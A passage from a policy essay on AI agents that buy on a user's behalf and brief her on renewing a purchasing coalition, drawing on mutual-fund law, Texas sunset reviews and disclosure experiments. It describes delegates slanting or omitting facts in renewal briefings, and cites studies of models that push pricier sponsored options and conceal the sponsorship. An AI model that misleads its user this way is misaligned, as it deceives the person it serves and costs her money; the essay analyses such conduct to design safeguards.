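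This rule also has gaps. Delegates that only share price information aren't transferring authority, although a separate limit on sharing user data might apply. If one company runs all the members' delegates and the coalition's negotiator, it could argue that no authority has passed to another entity. When the authorisation expires, Mara needs to give a new one, and her delegate briefs her on whether to do so. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, so if the delegate renewed without asking Mara, her membership would have to be settled under existing law.

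The records duty would let Mara check the briefing against the delegate's records. It covers actions taken on her behalf, which should include her 40 orders and might include turning down the March offer. It doesn't clearly cover comparisons that the delegate ran but left out of the briefing, and it can't cover prices that the delegate never looked up. If the coalition's negotiator made the purchases, the negotiator might hold the useful records instead, which is one more reason for the draft to extend the same duties to whoever receives Mara's authority.

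Enforcement would fall to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove a provider from its register and seek fines. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain why private lawsuits alone wouldn't be enough: users can't see this kind of breach, and each one loses little. Handing back the profit isn't much of a deterrent either. If the maker gains $15 from a tilted renewal and has a probability p of being caught, it needs to face a fine F on top of repayment, with

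(1 − p) × 15 ≤ p × F

before tilting stops paying. At a 1% chance of detection, F has to be at least $1,485 per renewal. The draft would have the FTC treat each affected user as a separate violation when it sets fines, so penalties on that scale are conceivable, but only if someone detects the tilt across many briefings.

A provider could also obtain certification from an independent body, which would create a presumption that it had complied. The draft excludes bodies that get most of their revenue from a single provider or platform. A body that got a third of its revenue from each of three providers would qualify, even though it depended entirely on the companies it certified.

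The draft defines a provider as any entity that operates or offers such an agent, so a coalition run by a company could count as one. If delegates had formed the coalition among themselves and no company ran it, the FTC could pursue only the individual delegates' providers. Each provider could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had gained nothing from Mara's renewal.

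## How fund advisers and public agencies are renewed

Fines and repayments come after Mara has renewed, but the law can also regulate the renewal itself. US mutual funds have to reapprove their managers' contracts every year, and Texas gives most of its state agencies an end date that only the legislature can postpone. In both cases, the party up for renewal supplies much of the evidence. Neither procedure involves AI, and the people who decide have lawyers or staff, which Mara doesn't. But both procedures have a track record going back decades.

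### A contract that needs approval every year

A mutual fund pools investors' money, and a firm called its adviser decides how to invest it. Formally, the fund hires the adviser, but Morley and Curtis (2010) point out in *Taking Exit Rights Seriously* that the adviser usually sets up the fund and picks its first directors. Mara would be in a similar position if her coalition's operator had supplied her delegate.

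Under Section 15 of the Investment Company Act of 1940, a fund's contract with its adviser continues past its first two years only if the directors or the shareholders approve it at least once a year. A majority of the directors with no interest in the contract must also approve it, voting in person at a meeting called for that purpose. The directors or the shareholders can end the contract at any time without penalty, on no more than 60 days' notice. It ends automatically if the adviser assigns it to another firm.

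The section also requires directors to request and evaluate whatever information is reasonably necessary to judge the contract's terms, and requires the adviser to supply it. Congress added these duties in 1970. *Implications of Investment Company Growth*, a 1966 report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, had observed that directors unaffiliated with the adviser necessarily got most of their information from others.

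A similar duty might have helped Mara with the offer her delegate turned down in March. The adviser's legal duty covers information reasonably necessary to judge the terms. That would seem to include an offer from a rival coalition, whether or not anyone asked about it.

### Who sets the questions

Courts have largely decided what fund directors should ask. Section 36(b) of the same Act makes the adviser a fiduciary with respect to its own pay and lets investors sue over excessive fees. Any money recovered goes to the fund and covers at most the year before the suit. In *Gartenberg v. Merrill Lynch Asset Management* (1982), a federal appeals court held that an adviser breaks this duty if its fee is out of all proportion to its work and couldn't have come from arm's-length bargaining between independent parties.

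The court looked at six factors, which translate fairly easily into questions about a purchasing coalition:

| *Gartenberg* factor | A question for Mara's delegate |
|---|---|
| Nature and quality of the services | What did the coalition buy for me, and what arrived late or faulty? |
| The adviser's profit from the fund | What did your maker and the coalition's operator earn from my membership? |
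| Side benefits to the adviser | What else do they gain, for instance from my data? |
| Economies of scale | Did costs per member fall as the coalition grew, and did I get a share? |
| Comparable fees | What would the same orders have cost me alone, or in another coalition? |
| Independence and care of the directors | Who checked these answers, and who pays them? |

In *Jones v. Harris Associates* (2010), the US Supreme Court unanimously adopted the *Gartenberg* test. If disinterested directors have considered the relevant factors, courts must give their approval of the fee considerable weight, even if a judge would have weighed them differently. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2010) expected little change in how boards review fees, because the SEC's disclosure rules had already more or less made the *Gartenberg* factors part of the annual process.

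A fixed list of questions would have prevented some of the slanting in Mara's briefing. Her delegate could still mention that she paid $600 less than list price, but it would also have to answer the fifth question and disclose that the coalition left her $20 worse off than buying alone. Whoever writes the list should do it before the year starts, when nobody knows which questions will make the coalition look good.

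The Supreme Court warned against relying too heavily on what other advisers charge, since those fees may not come from real bargaining either. Mara has the same reason to be careful about comparing her coalition's fee with those of other coalitions. If delegates everywhere lean toward renewal, every coalition can raise its fee a little each year and her coalition's will always look normal, so solo prices are a better check.

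The weight courts give to a properly run review also has a drawback. Morley and Curtis reported in 2010 that investors had won very few fee cases at trial, if any, though many had settled. A maker could likewise cite a completed questionnaire as proof that Mara's renewal was sound, even though it would prove only that someone had filled it in.

### How often boards replace advisers

Fund boards almost always renew their advisers' contracts. In a letter to the SEC, *Proposed rule S7-08-04*, Kuhnen (2004) reported that very few US funds renegotiated their advisory contracts or switched advisers between 1993 and 2002. Those that did later performed better and attracted more money. This suggests that other boards should have switched too, although the funds that switched may have been the ones with the most to gain.

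A later draft of Kuhnen's work makes such changes look less rare, reporting that nearly 30% of funds changed managers at least once in that decade and nearly 16% did so in 2001 alone. Morley and Curtis think boards didn't initiate these changes, and that one adviser was usually selling the fund to another with the board's agreement. Shareholders have to vote on a change of manager, so a dispute between a board and an adviser would have left a public record, and the industry professionals they spoke to could recall only two significant ones. The clustering of changes in 2001 also looks more like a wave of sales than directors suddenly becoming stricter.

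The board of the Navellier Funds tried to change managers in 1997, but shareholders rejected the change. A year later, the independent directors of the Yacktman Fund fought its adviser in public, and shareholders removed the directors. Boards sometimes succeed in replacing an adviser. Financial Planning's *Fund Board Fires its Second Adviser* covers one that did, but quotes a fund lawyer who calls termination "pretty rare".

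Kuhnen (2009), in *Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that directors and advisory firms preferred to hire those they had dealt with more in the past. The *Internet Appendix for “Business Networks, Corporate Governance, and Contracting”* (2009) shows that firms with closer ties to a fund's board or lower fees were more likely to be hired as sub-advisers, the outside firms that invest some or all of a fund's money. After Kuhnen accounted for factors such as size and specialism, a candidate's past performance did not improve its chances.

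Kuhnen found no evidence that closer ties left shareholders better or worse off overall. Fund families (groups of funds sold under one brand) with closer ties do have higher expenses, but families also differ in many other ways. So a preference for familiar partners can strongly affect who gets the work without clearly harming the people who pay for it. Mara's delegate might similarly favour suppliers it knows, but that alone wouldn't show that she had lost money.

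### Captured boards or satisfied investors

One explanation for near-automatic renewal is that advisers have captured the boards. The adviser picked the first board and supplies most of what later boards read. The Investment Company Institute, the funds' trade association, summarizes the critics' charge that independent directors renew contracts year after year regardless of performance and tolerate excessive fees.

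The Independent Directors Council's *Overview of Mutual Fund Governance* gives directors' reasons for treating dismissal of a fund's manager as a last resort. People buy a fund because they want a particular manager, so firing that manager would go against their choice. It would also be like replacing a company's entire operational staff rather than its chief executive. Directors therefore press for improvements instead, such as a lower fee or a new portfolio manager. The Navellier and Yacktman votes fit this account.

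Morley and Curtis offer a third account, which doesn't depend on whether boards are good or bad. When investors leave a mutual fund, it pays them their share of its assets in cash. Suppose two funds hold identical assets, but one charges higher fees. Shares in both cost the same today because the price is based on the funds' assets, not their future fees. An investor in the expensive fund could campaign for lower fees or move to the cheaper fund at no loss. Moving is nearly always the better choice, even for large and sophisticated investors, so no investor has much reason to watch the board.

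On this view, a high renewal rate is little evidence of whether investors are content, because the discontented have already left. The important factor is how easily they could leave. Mara's renewal decision is then closer to an investor's choice to sell than to the directors' annual vote on behalf of everyone, because she decides only for herself and leaves if she says no.

Easy exit helps inattentive people the least. Morley and Curtis cite many studies in which fund investors neglect their investments or choose them for the wrong reasons. In an ordinary company, such people may benefit when a large shareholder forces a change, but in a mutual fund the large investor sells instead, which doesn't help those who stay. In a coalition, too, the careful households could leave, and the inattentive ones would keep paying a fee that nobody is left to contest.

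### What the threat of dismissal does

*The Risk of Outsourcing* (Lee, Patel and Venkatesan, 2026), a study of US equity funds from 1999 to 2024, found that poor performance raised the chance of closure 60% more for funds run by outside firms (sub-advisers) than for funds run in-house. It also cites Arnold and colleagues (2025), who found that poor performance drives sub-adviser changes and that replacing a weak sub-adviser improves returns. But Saffi's *Competition in Sub-advised Mutual Funds* found no improvement after sub-adviser changes at 426 funds between 1995 and 2016, so it is still unclear whether replacing sub-advisers helps investors.

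The fund family usually makes these decisions, and it has professional staff and loses business if a fund does badly. This might suggest that incumbents get proper scrutiny when someone capable has a reason to look. The satisfied-investor account can also explain the contrast. People who bought the family's brand may never have heard of the sub-adviser, so replacing it doesn't go against their choice.

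Lee and colleagues also found that, among funds close to their benchmark halfway through the year, outsourced funds raised their risk in the second half about twice as much as in-house funds did. A sub-adviser in that position has a strong reason to take more risk. If the gamble pays off, it keeps the contract, and if it fails, it loses a contract it might have lost anyway. The median firm in their sample managed only one fund. The outsourced funds that raised their risk most accounted for the average shortfall in outsourced funds' returns, 0.11 percentage points a quarter.

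A coalition with an annual renewal could be tempted in the same way. Suppose that by autumn it is on course to leave Mara $20 worse off than buying alone, and she'll renew only if it has saved her money. It can sign a heating-oil deal that is equally likely to save her $60 or cost her $100. The deal loses her $20 on average, but it gives the coalition a 50% chance of ending the year with a $40 saving for her and being renewed. Without the deal, it would certainly fall short. Judging the coalition on several years' results would weaken this temptation, and so would checking how much of the result came from one or two large orders.

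Some fund families restrain the extra risk-taking by putting the sub-adviser's name in the fund's name, hiring a nearby firm, or splitting the fund between several firms. In funds with at least one of these arrangements, the extra risk-taking was 62% lower on average. The first arrangement is probably the easiest for a coalition to copy, by publishing its results under the operator's name.

### How Texas reviews its agencies

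Texas started its sunset reviews in 1977. Most agencies come up every 12 years, and the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Guide to the Texas Sunset Process* (2006) lays out what happens:

1. The agency writes a self-evaluation report and briefs the commission's staff on its work.
2. The staff evaluate that report, plan their own review, and talk to interest groups and other agencies that the decision would affect.
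3. The staff publish a report with recommendations, and the agency responds.
4. The commission holds a public hearing and decides what to recommend.
5. The legislature passes a bill continuing the agency, usually with changes, or the agency begins a one-year wind-down.

The agency makes its case first, but others can contradict it before anyone decides. Its critics can talk to the staff and testify at the hearing, and the agency has to answer a published report it didn't write. Mara hears only from the party seeking renewal before she decides. State law also lists the review criteria, so the agency can't define success for itself.

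According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and another 54 while moving or merging their functions, equal to about 7% and 9% of the number of reviews. The results of a single session look similar. The commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007) lists 14 agencies continued, one abolished, and one abolished with its functions transferred.

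The commission also reports $1.1 billion in savings and added revenue, and since 1985 a return of $17 for every dollar of its own budget. These are its own figures, and it has a stake in showing that its reviews are worthwhile. Still, agencies that survive a review usually come out of it changed. In 2007 the legislature extended the date for one agency, the Office of State-Federal Relations, by only two years so that the commission could keep evaluating it. Similarly, when her briefing leaves her unsure, Mara could renew for three months and ask for the missing prices.

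### Lapse or continuation by default

Fund contracts and agencies both end if nobody acts, yet they nearly always continue. Automatic expiry evidently leads to few lapses when it is somebody's job to hold the vote. Fund directors have to meet every year, and legislators know which agencies are up for review.

Unlike fund directors, ordinary people often fail to act when a decision is left to them. Employers get far more pension plan members by enrolling workers unless they object than by waiting for them to sign up. Fund investors show the same inertia about voting. According to Morley and Curtis, funds that needed a shareholder vote on a non-routine matter usually couldn't get enough participation at the first attempt, and often had to adjourn three or more times. The Investment Company Institute's *The Costly Voting Structure for US Funds Needs an Overhaul* says that small investors don't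 vote because they don't see the issues as central to their investments, not because they object. If advisory contracts depended on those investors voting every year, many contracts would presumably lapse without anyone wanting them to. Mara is more like those investors than like a fund director.

Which default suits her depends on how a member who pays no attention would fare. In the earlier example, renewing is worth +10 to her if the coalition will serve her well and −20 if it won't. With a probability p of good service, renewing without looking is worth

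10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

which is positive when p is above two thirds. Suppose that she reads an honest briefing half the time and otherwise does nothing:

| Chance of good service | Average gain if membership lapses by default | Average gain if it renews by default |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 8 |

Lapsing by default does slightly better for a doubtful coalition. For a reliable one, it leaves Mara 3.5 worse off, because half the time she forgets to renew a good arrangement and loses it.

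The table leaves out how the default affects the delegate. If membership lapses unless Mara says yes, a delegate biased toward renewal has to get her attention and make a case that she can question. If membership renews unless she says no, the delegate does best by keeping quiet, or by sending a dull notice at a busy time, when she may ignore it. But lapsing by default also lets members drift out of a good coalition by accident. For a coalition whose members mostly do well, giving the delegate a reason to alert them has to be worth those accidental lapses.

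A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2019 used the opposite default. It provided for a sunset review of one investigative office, which could still expose problems, but the office would survive even if nobody voted to continue it.

Lapsing by default can also give too much power to whoever controls the renewal. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, an advocacy group that favours smaller government, complains that special interests can use sunset bills to expand agencies because the legislature treats the bills as "must pass". The mechanism is plausible, despite the foundation's political aim. Mara's coalition could offer renewal only as a package with a higher fee or wider access to her data, and she might accept to keep the discounts. Fund law separates renewal from changes to the terms. Morley and Curtis explain that directors can renew an existing contract, but a material change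 such as a higher fee needs shareholder approval. Mara could have the same protection if she could always renew on the old terms and decide separately on any new ones.

### When a lapse is an accident

Letting an advisory contract lapse by oversight can harm a fund, because nobody may then lawfully manage its money. SEC rules limit the harm by allowing interim contracts of up to 150 days without a shareholder vote, as Lee and colleagues note. Texas gives an abolished agency a year to wind down. In the briefing that favoured renewal, by contrast, Mara's membership ended at midnight.

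If her membership lapsed by accident, she might have to pay full price for a boiler repair in January or join a waiting list to get back in. A 60-day grace period would prevent most of that. The coalition could keep filling her orders on the old terms but make no new commitments in her name. The period has to end, because extending it automatically would turn the sunset clause into automatic renewal. She should also get a reminder from somewhere other than her delegate, such as her bank or her calendar, in case the delegate favors leaving and doesn't mention the date.

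A grace period also makes the deadline less useful as a sales tactic, because a warning that membership ends at midnight is much less alarming if nothing changes then.

### Cheap exit between renewals

Under the 60-day rule, a fund board that renews by mistake can correct it without waiting a year. The same right would reduce the harm a bad briefing could do to Mara. Suppose the loss of 20 in a bad year builds up evenly. If she can leave on 60 days' notice and spots the problem at once, she loses only about 3.3. Renewing is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3.3, or about 4.7 on average, even if her delegate recommends renewal every time. With an honest delegate, she would average 6. The bias therefore reduces her average gain by about 1.3, whereas without the right to leave early it could eliminate the whole 6.

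But most of that protection depends on how soon she notices a problem. If she takes six months to notice and then gives notice to leave, she loses about 13.3 in a bad year, and renewing on the delegate's word is worth only 0.7. She would also normally learn of the problem from her delegate. A right to leave at any time therefore works best with regular information that doesn't come from the delegate, such as a monthly quote from an outside shop for the same basket of goods.

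People must also be able to leave without facing high fees or other large obstacles. For fund investors, Morley and Curtis consider exit charges, taxes, pension plans that offer only a few funds, and the effort of finding something better. They judge these obstacles to be small for most investors, because investors leave with the full value of their share in cash. A coalition has no obvious equivalent to that payout. To leave on similar terms, Mara would need to take her purchase history and supplier accounts with her, and perhaps keep any discount the coalition had negotiated with her data. Otherwise, she loses something by leaving even if her contract has no exit penalty.

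### A reviewer for someone who has no board

The people who decide on fund contracts have much more support than Mara, who has an evening and one page. The Investment Company Institute reports that independent directors had separate legal counsel at 91% of fund complexes in 2016, up from 64% in 1998. Boards meet seven times a year on average, according to the trade publication PLANADVISER. The Independent Directors Council describes an annual review of hundreds or even thousands of pages, often with help from outside consultants.

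The arrangements also differ in who picks and pays the reviewer. In Texas, the agency under review neither picks nor pays the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission. The Speaker of the House and the Lieutenant Governor appoint the commissioners, most of them legislators, and the commission hires its own director and staff. A fund's adviser chooses the first directors, but after that the independent directors nominate their own successors and set their own pay. The adviser can't fire them, as the Independent Directors Council stresses, but Yacktman's adviser persuaded the shareholders to do so.

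The evidence on whether independent directors help investors is mixed. In *Literature Review on Independent Mutual Fund Chairs and Directors*, Spatt (2006), then the SEC's chief economist, found that boards with more independent directors were more likely to take particular steps that benefit investors, such as approving lower fees or merging poorly performing funds sooner. Across funds in general, he found little consistent evidence linking board composition to lower fees and higher returns. Every US mutual fund has a board, so researchers can't compare funds with and without one.

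Mara can't hire a commission, and a thorough review of her 40 orders would cost far more than the $20 at issue, but the coalition's members could share the cost of a review. If 10,000 households each paid $2 a year, they would have $20,000 for a human auditor or a separate AI to go through the coalition's accounts, collect outside prices and publish a report before the renewal date. The members would have to choose and pay the reviewer themselves. They might not bother, for the reason Morley and Curtis give: a household careful enough to want a review can leave instead. The coalition could solve this problem by adding the $2 to everyone's fee, as long as the operator had no say in who got the money.

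A shared review would cover what the members have in common, such as prices, fees and rejected offers. It couldn't measure how much the free repairs or the time saved are worth to Mara, so even with a good review, her delegate would still have to provide part of the briefing.

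## Disclosing the delegate's stake

Even with a good outside review, Mara's delegate would write part of her briefing, so it could at least tell her what it gains if she renews. Lawmakers and professional bodies like disclosure, which is easy to carry out and lets advisers keep the money they make from the conflict. Fiduciary law also relies on it, because people can't consent to a conflict they don't know about. But experiments with human advisers have found that disclosure can make advice worse and, surprisingly, make people more likely to follow it.

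### What Mara would need to know

The least her delegate could write is "I may benefit if you renew." Mara would learn that she should be careful, but not how careful, or about what. A more useful disclosure might include the following, with invented details:

| Subject | What the delegate could write |
|---|---|
| Its maker's gain | "My maker gets $15 of your $120 fee if you renew and nothing if you leave." |
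| Its own gain | "If you leave, I can no longer see what other members pay." |
| Its partners' gain | "Without your orders, the other members would pay about $30 more next year between them." |
| Changes since a merger | "You asked me to put quick delivery first. Since the merger, I have put low prices first." |
| Its measured lean | "In tests, I recommended leaving only if it would save $60. The same model with no stake did so at $20." |
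| What the briefing leaves out | "I turned down another coalition's offer in March, and I haven't checked what you would have paid alone." |

The amounts matter because a maker that earns $15 from a renewal has less reason to slant the briefing than one that earns $60. But the size of a gain is a poor guide to the size of the bias. Cain points out in a doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that you would need to know how strongly someone holds to professional norms and how tempting they find the money to judge how far a conflict has distorted their advice. People also tend to look for deliberate corruption, but research suggests that the bias is more often unintentional.

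With an AI delegate, though, the maker could measure the bias with a role-swap test, and Mara could then read the result in the disclosure instead of guessing the bias from the $15.

The disclosure can include the line about a merger only if somebody recorded Mara's priorities before the merger and kept the record outside the merged agent's control. Otherwise the agent's new goals would influence how it described her old ones. The line about omissions is the only one that helps her judge the coalition rather than the delegate.

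### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

The best-known experiment on disclosure is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). According to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), some participants guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Others, who had better information about the jar, advised them. In two of the three conditions, the advisers earned money only if the guesses were too high, and in one of those two, the guessers learned this from a handwritten note.

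Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. As a result, advisers earned more and guessers earned less with disclosure than without it. The team got much the same result when people estimated the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may inflate it in advance, and an adviser who has warned the listener may feel entitled to look after their own interests. The evidence for the second is better. In follow-up studies reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), participants judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it. In a test of the first explanation, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure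 made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down to avoid looking suspicious.

In a later experiment, disclosure made advice much more biased. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, showed 97 advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them that 409 were filled in. Each advised a partner who had seen only nine of the dots and would earn $5 for an estimate within ten of the truth. The adviser earned $5 if the partner's estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Disclosing the adviser's incentive raised the average error in the advice from 29 dots too high to 92, and in the partners' estimates from 14 too high to 100. Partners who got the disclosure trusted their advisers less, but they didn't give lower estimates.

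Part of the trouble is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain cites an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the result as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Their guesses shifted toward that year, even though they knew it came from their phone number. Mara's delegate could truthfully tell her that she paid $600 less than list price. If she then learns about the $15, she might cut the $600 to $300 and feel properly sceptical, even though the coalition cost her $20 more than buying alone would have.

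### Trusting the advice less and following it more

Mara might also feel awkward about saying no. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran six experiments on this in *The Burden of Disclosure*. In the first, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh were paired as chooser and adviser. The chooser picked between two lotteries, each decided by a die roll. Lottery A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pilot had preferred it. The chooser saw the full list of prizes and the adviser's recommendation, and the adviser stood by and watched the choice.

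When advisers got a prize whichever lottery the chooser took, 93% of choosers took A, the better one. Other advisers got a prize only if the chooser took B, and most of them recommended it. When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of choosers took B, compared with 76% when they disclosed it.

Choosers who got the disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also reported more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about turning the advice down. "I get a prize if you choose B" is a warning, but a chooser can easily hear it as a request. Loewenstein and colleagues add that rejecting the advice after a disclosure can feel like calling the adviser corrupt, when before it would only have suggested different tastes.

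With a top prize of $50 instead of $20, disclosure still raised the share who took the worse lottery from 30% to 75%. The effect also held when each lottery had a mystery prize that only the adviser knew about, which made the advice worth hearing.

Four changes did ease the pressure. In each row below, the comparison group got the disclosure from the adviser in person and chose in the adviser's presence:

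| Change | Took the worse lottery, comparison group | Took the worse lottery, with the change |
|---|---|---|
| A note from the researchers disclosed the conflict, and the adviser knew about the note | 77% | 60% |
| The same kind of note, but the adviser didn't know about it | 77% | 43% |
| Choosers could reconsider after the adviser had left | 71% | 41% |
| Choosers made their only choice after the adviser had left | 71% | 42% |

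Disclosure still did harm with each of these changes. Among people who chose in private, 42% took the worse lottery with disclosure, compared with 12% without it.

It would be easy to have Mara's bank or a consumer group make the disclosure, and to add a grace period after the renewal date so that she could change her mind. Keeping her decision private from the delegate would be harder, because the delegate normally carries it out and so learns of it at once. She could instead file the decision herself on the coalition's website. If the delegate reads her email, hiding the warning from it would be harder still.

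### When disclosure works better

Unlike the guessers in the coin-jar experiment, who had to guess, Mara can leave. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) reports a similar experiment with 202 students that included a way to opt out. Half were investors, who started with 100 points and could put any number of them, including none, into a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor predicted a hidden number to within ten, and halved otherwise. The advisers knew more about the number and earned a bonus that rose with the investor's prediction, but only if the investor put something in.

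| Condition | Average bias in the advice | Investor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 20 | 93 points |
| Disclosure | 15 | 112 points |
| Penalties, no disclosure | 20 | 102 points |
| Disclosure and penalties | 10 | 134 points |

Disclosure alone made the advice slightly less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant. An adviser who looks greedy may scare the investor away. Without penalties, 22% of investors put nothing in after a disclosure, while everyone who hadn't received one invested. There was a clear improvement when investors could also choose, at a cost to themselves, to have bad advice penalised. Only 15% of investors with both protections used the penalty, so the threat of it seems to have been enough.

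That is encouraging for a renewal, where the delegate's maker also loses if Mara walks away. But the experiment always penalised an adviser whose advice was more than ten off, provided the investor had asked for it and lost money. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure tends to succeed in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Nobody shows Mara a hidden number to check the advice against, and a slanted briefing looks much like an honest misjudgement.

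Disclosure works best when the adviser can still get rid of the conflict. In their second dot-estimation experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between earning $5 if their partner's estimate was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Of the advisers who knew their choice would stay secret, 63% took the conflicted $10 deal, compared with 33% of those who had to disclose it. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it. The share of partners who came within ten dots of the right answer was 35% with disclosure, compared with 14% without it.

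Voluntary disclosure worked about as well in a third experiment, where 39% of advisers took the conflicted deal when it stayed secret, 16% when they had to disclose it, and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose it. Partners learned if an adviser had chosen to stay silent, which presumably helped. A maker could similarly drop the $15 so that its delegate can tell every customer it has nothing to declare, but that wouldn't remove a stake from shared data or a merger.

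Companies may also evade disclosure rules. Cain warns that people go to some trouble to avoid the technical conditions that trigger them. For example, the coalition could replace the $15 with an annual "data services" contract that depends loosely on membership. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) cites research finding that doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer drugs of several kinds after a disclosure law. But a federal law barely changed average payments from drug companies, which paid more to fewer doctors.

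### Reputation and repeated advice

A company that sells delegates for years has a reputation to protect, which might discourage slanted briefings. Deck and Tracy tested this idea in an experiment where 72 people gave or received advice about pairs of coin jars. An adviser estimated the value of both jars for a client and earned 50 cents if the client picked jar A. Clients rated advisers from one to five stars and saw earlier ratings when choosing between two advisers. Being chosen paid an adviser 75 cents, and each extra star over the rival raised the chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points.

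When that much depended on reputation, advisers who didn't have to disclose showed no bias toward jar A. Disclosure seems to have partly undone this effect of reputation. Once clients knew about the 50 cents, advisers valued a jar 52 cents higher on average when it was jar A than when it was jar B, though the difference is only marginally significant in the strictest analysis. Given the same pair of estimates, clients who knew about the bonus were also about ten percentage points more likely to pick the jar that earned it.

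Sah and colleagues cite a more favourable study, by Koch and Schmidt, which suggests that disclosure may reduce bias when the same two people deal with each other repeatedly and reputation counts. Mara deals with the same delegate every year, but she would need 29 years to get as much practice as Deck and Tracy's experiment provided in 29 rounds, each followed by some evidence of how good the advice had been.

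### AI systems with a sponsor

The closest tests of AI involve sponsored products. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as travel agents for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but left the decision to them. When users had to choose between two flights, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much.

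In another test, a user asked to book a flight on a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. So Mara probably shouldn't count on her delegate to volunteer its stake.

She also could not treat openness as a sign of good advice. Grok 4.1 Fast was one of the more open models, hiding the sponsorship in a little over a third of cases, but it recommended the expensive flight 83% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended it only 28% of the time and almost never mentioned the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored alternative. Disclosure and recommendations were measured in different tasks, but the results suggest that a model can be honest about its stake without resisting it, and vice versa.

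*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment on what disclosure does for users. In it, 2,012 people who read e-books each chose a book using either an ordinary search page or one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored".

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
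|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| AI with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI told to promote them without people noticing | 40.7% |

The labels and warning lowered the figure by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anything from nothing to a drop of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. After people chose, the researchers explained the whole set-up and again offered them $1 in place of their book. The share who kept the book fell by 5 points among those who had seen labels, about as much as among those who hadn't. The labels apparently conveyed little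 of what people learned from the full explanation.

The models seemed to succeed more through how they treated the other books than by praising the sponsored ones. Caveats about the unsponsored books, and flat descriptions of them, were most strongly linked to people choosing a sponsored one. If renewal briefings worked this way, the slant would mostly be in what the delegate wrote about leaving. Telling Mara "I haven't checked what you would have paid alone" points her to that part of the briefing, which "My maker gets $15" doesn't do.

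### Asking for facts instead of motives

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test with twelve models and tried a different remedy, in which the user added a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on average across ten open models, and from 53% to zero across two older OpenAI models.

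Maier and colleagues measured what models recommended, while the book experiment measured what people chose, so this isn't a direct comparison with the labels. Still, the size of the change suggests that Mara might do better to ask her delegate for the cost comparison than for a disclosure of its stake. Before it recommends anything, she could have it list what her orders would cost, including fees, in the current coalition, in the rival coalition and alone.

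The table would be less reliable for her than for the travellers, whose fares were known. Her year in the coalition cost $4,520 with the fee. If her delegate estimates the cost of buying alone at $4,700 instead of $4,500, a neutral-looking table will show her saving $180 rather than losing $20. The table should therefore state where each figure came from, so that she can check one or two herself.

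### Which findings apply to a delegate

The findings about people who receive advice probably apply to Mara with little change, since she is a person. The book experiment suggests that people also discount advice too little when the adviser is an AI.

It is less clear whether an AI would exaggerate more after disclosing its stake. In the book experiment, the models used nearly the same persuasive techniques with and without labels, though with labels they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because the researchers had told the models to persuade, and a delegate that merely leans toward renewal might behave differently. Training could also make a delegate exaggerate more after disclosure, without any feeling of entitlement. If a maker had to add disclosures, saw renewals fall, and then trained its delegates on whatever wording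 won renewals back, the new briefings would be more slanted than the old ones.

The pressure to oblige is the hardest to predict. In the lottery experiments, a stranger stood there hoping for a prize, whereas few people would be embarrassed to deny a software company $15. But some users do respond to an AI's apparent needs, as when companion apps kept people talking by claiming to need them. Mara may also feel that leaving lets the other households down if she reads that they will pay more without her. Telling her the amount, such as $30 split among thousands of households, should weaken that feeling, and so should having someone other than the delegate tell her.

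The finding about avoidable conflicts applies to the maker, which chooses its own business model, not to the delegate. Most advisers who turned down a conflicted deal in Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment gave ethical reasons, and turning it down cost them money on average. A company might be less moved by ethical reasons but would still want to avoid a disclosure that drives customers to a rival.

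### What disclosure is worth to Mara

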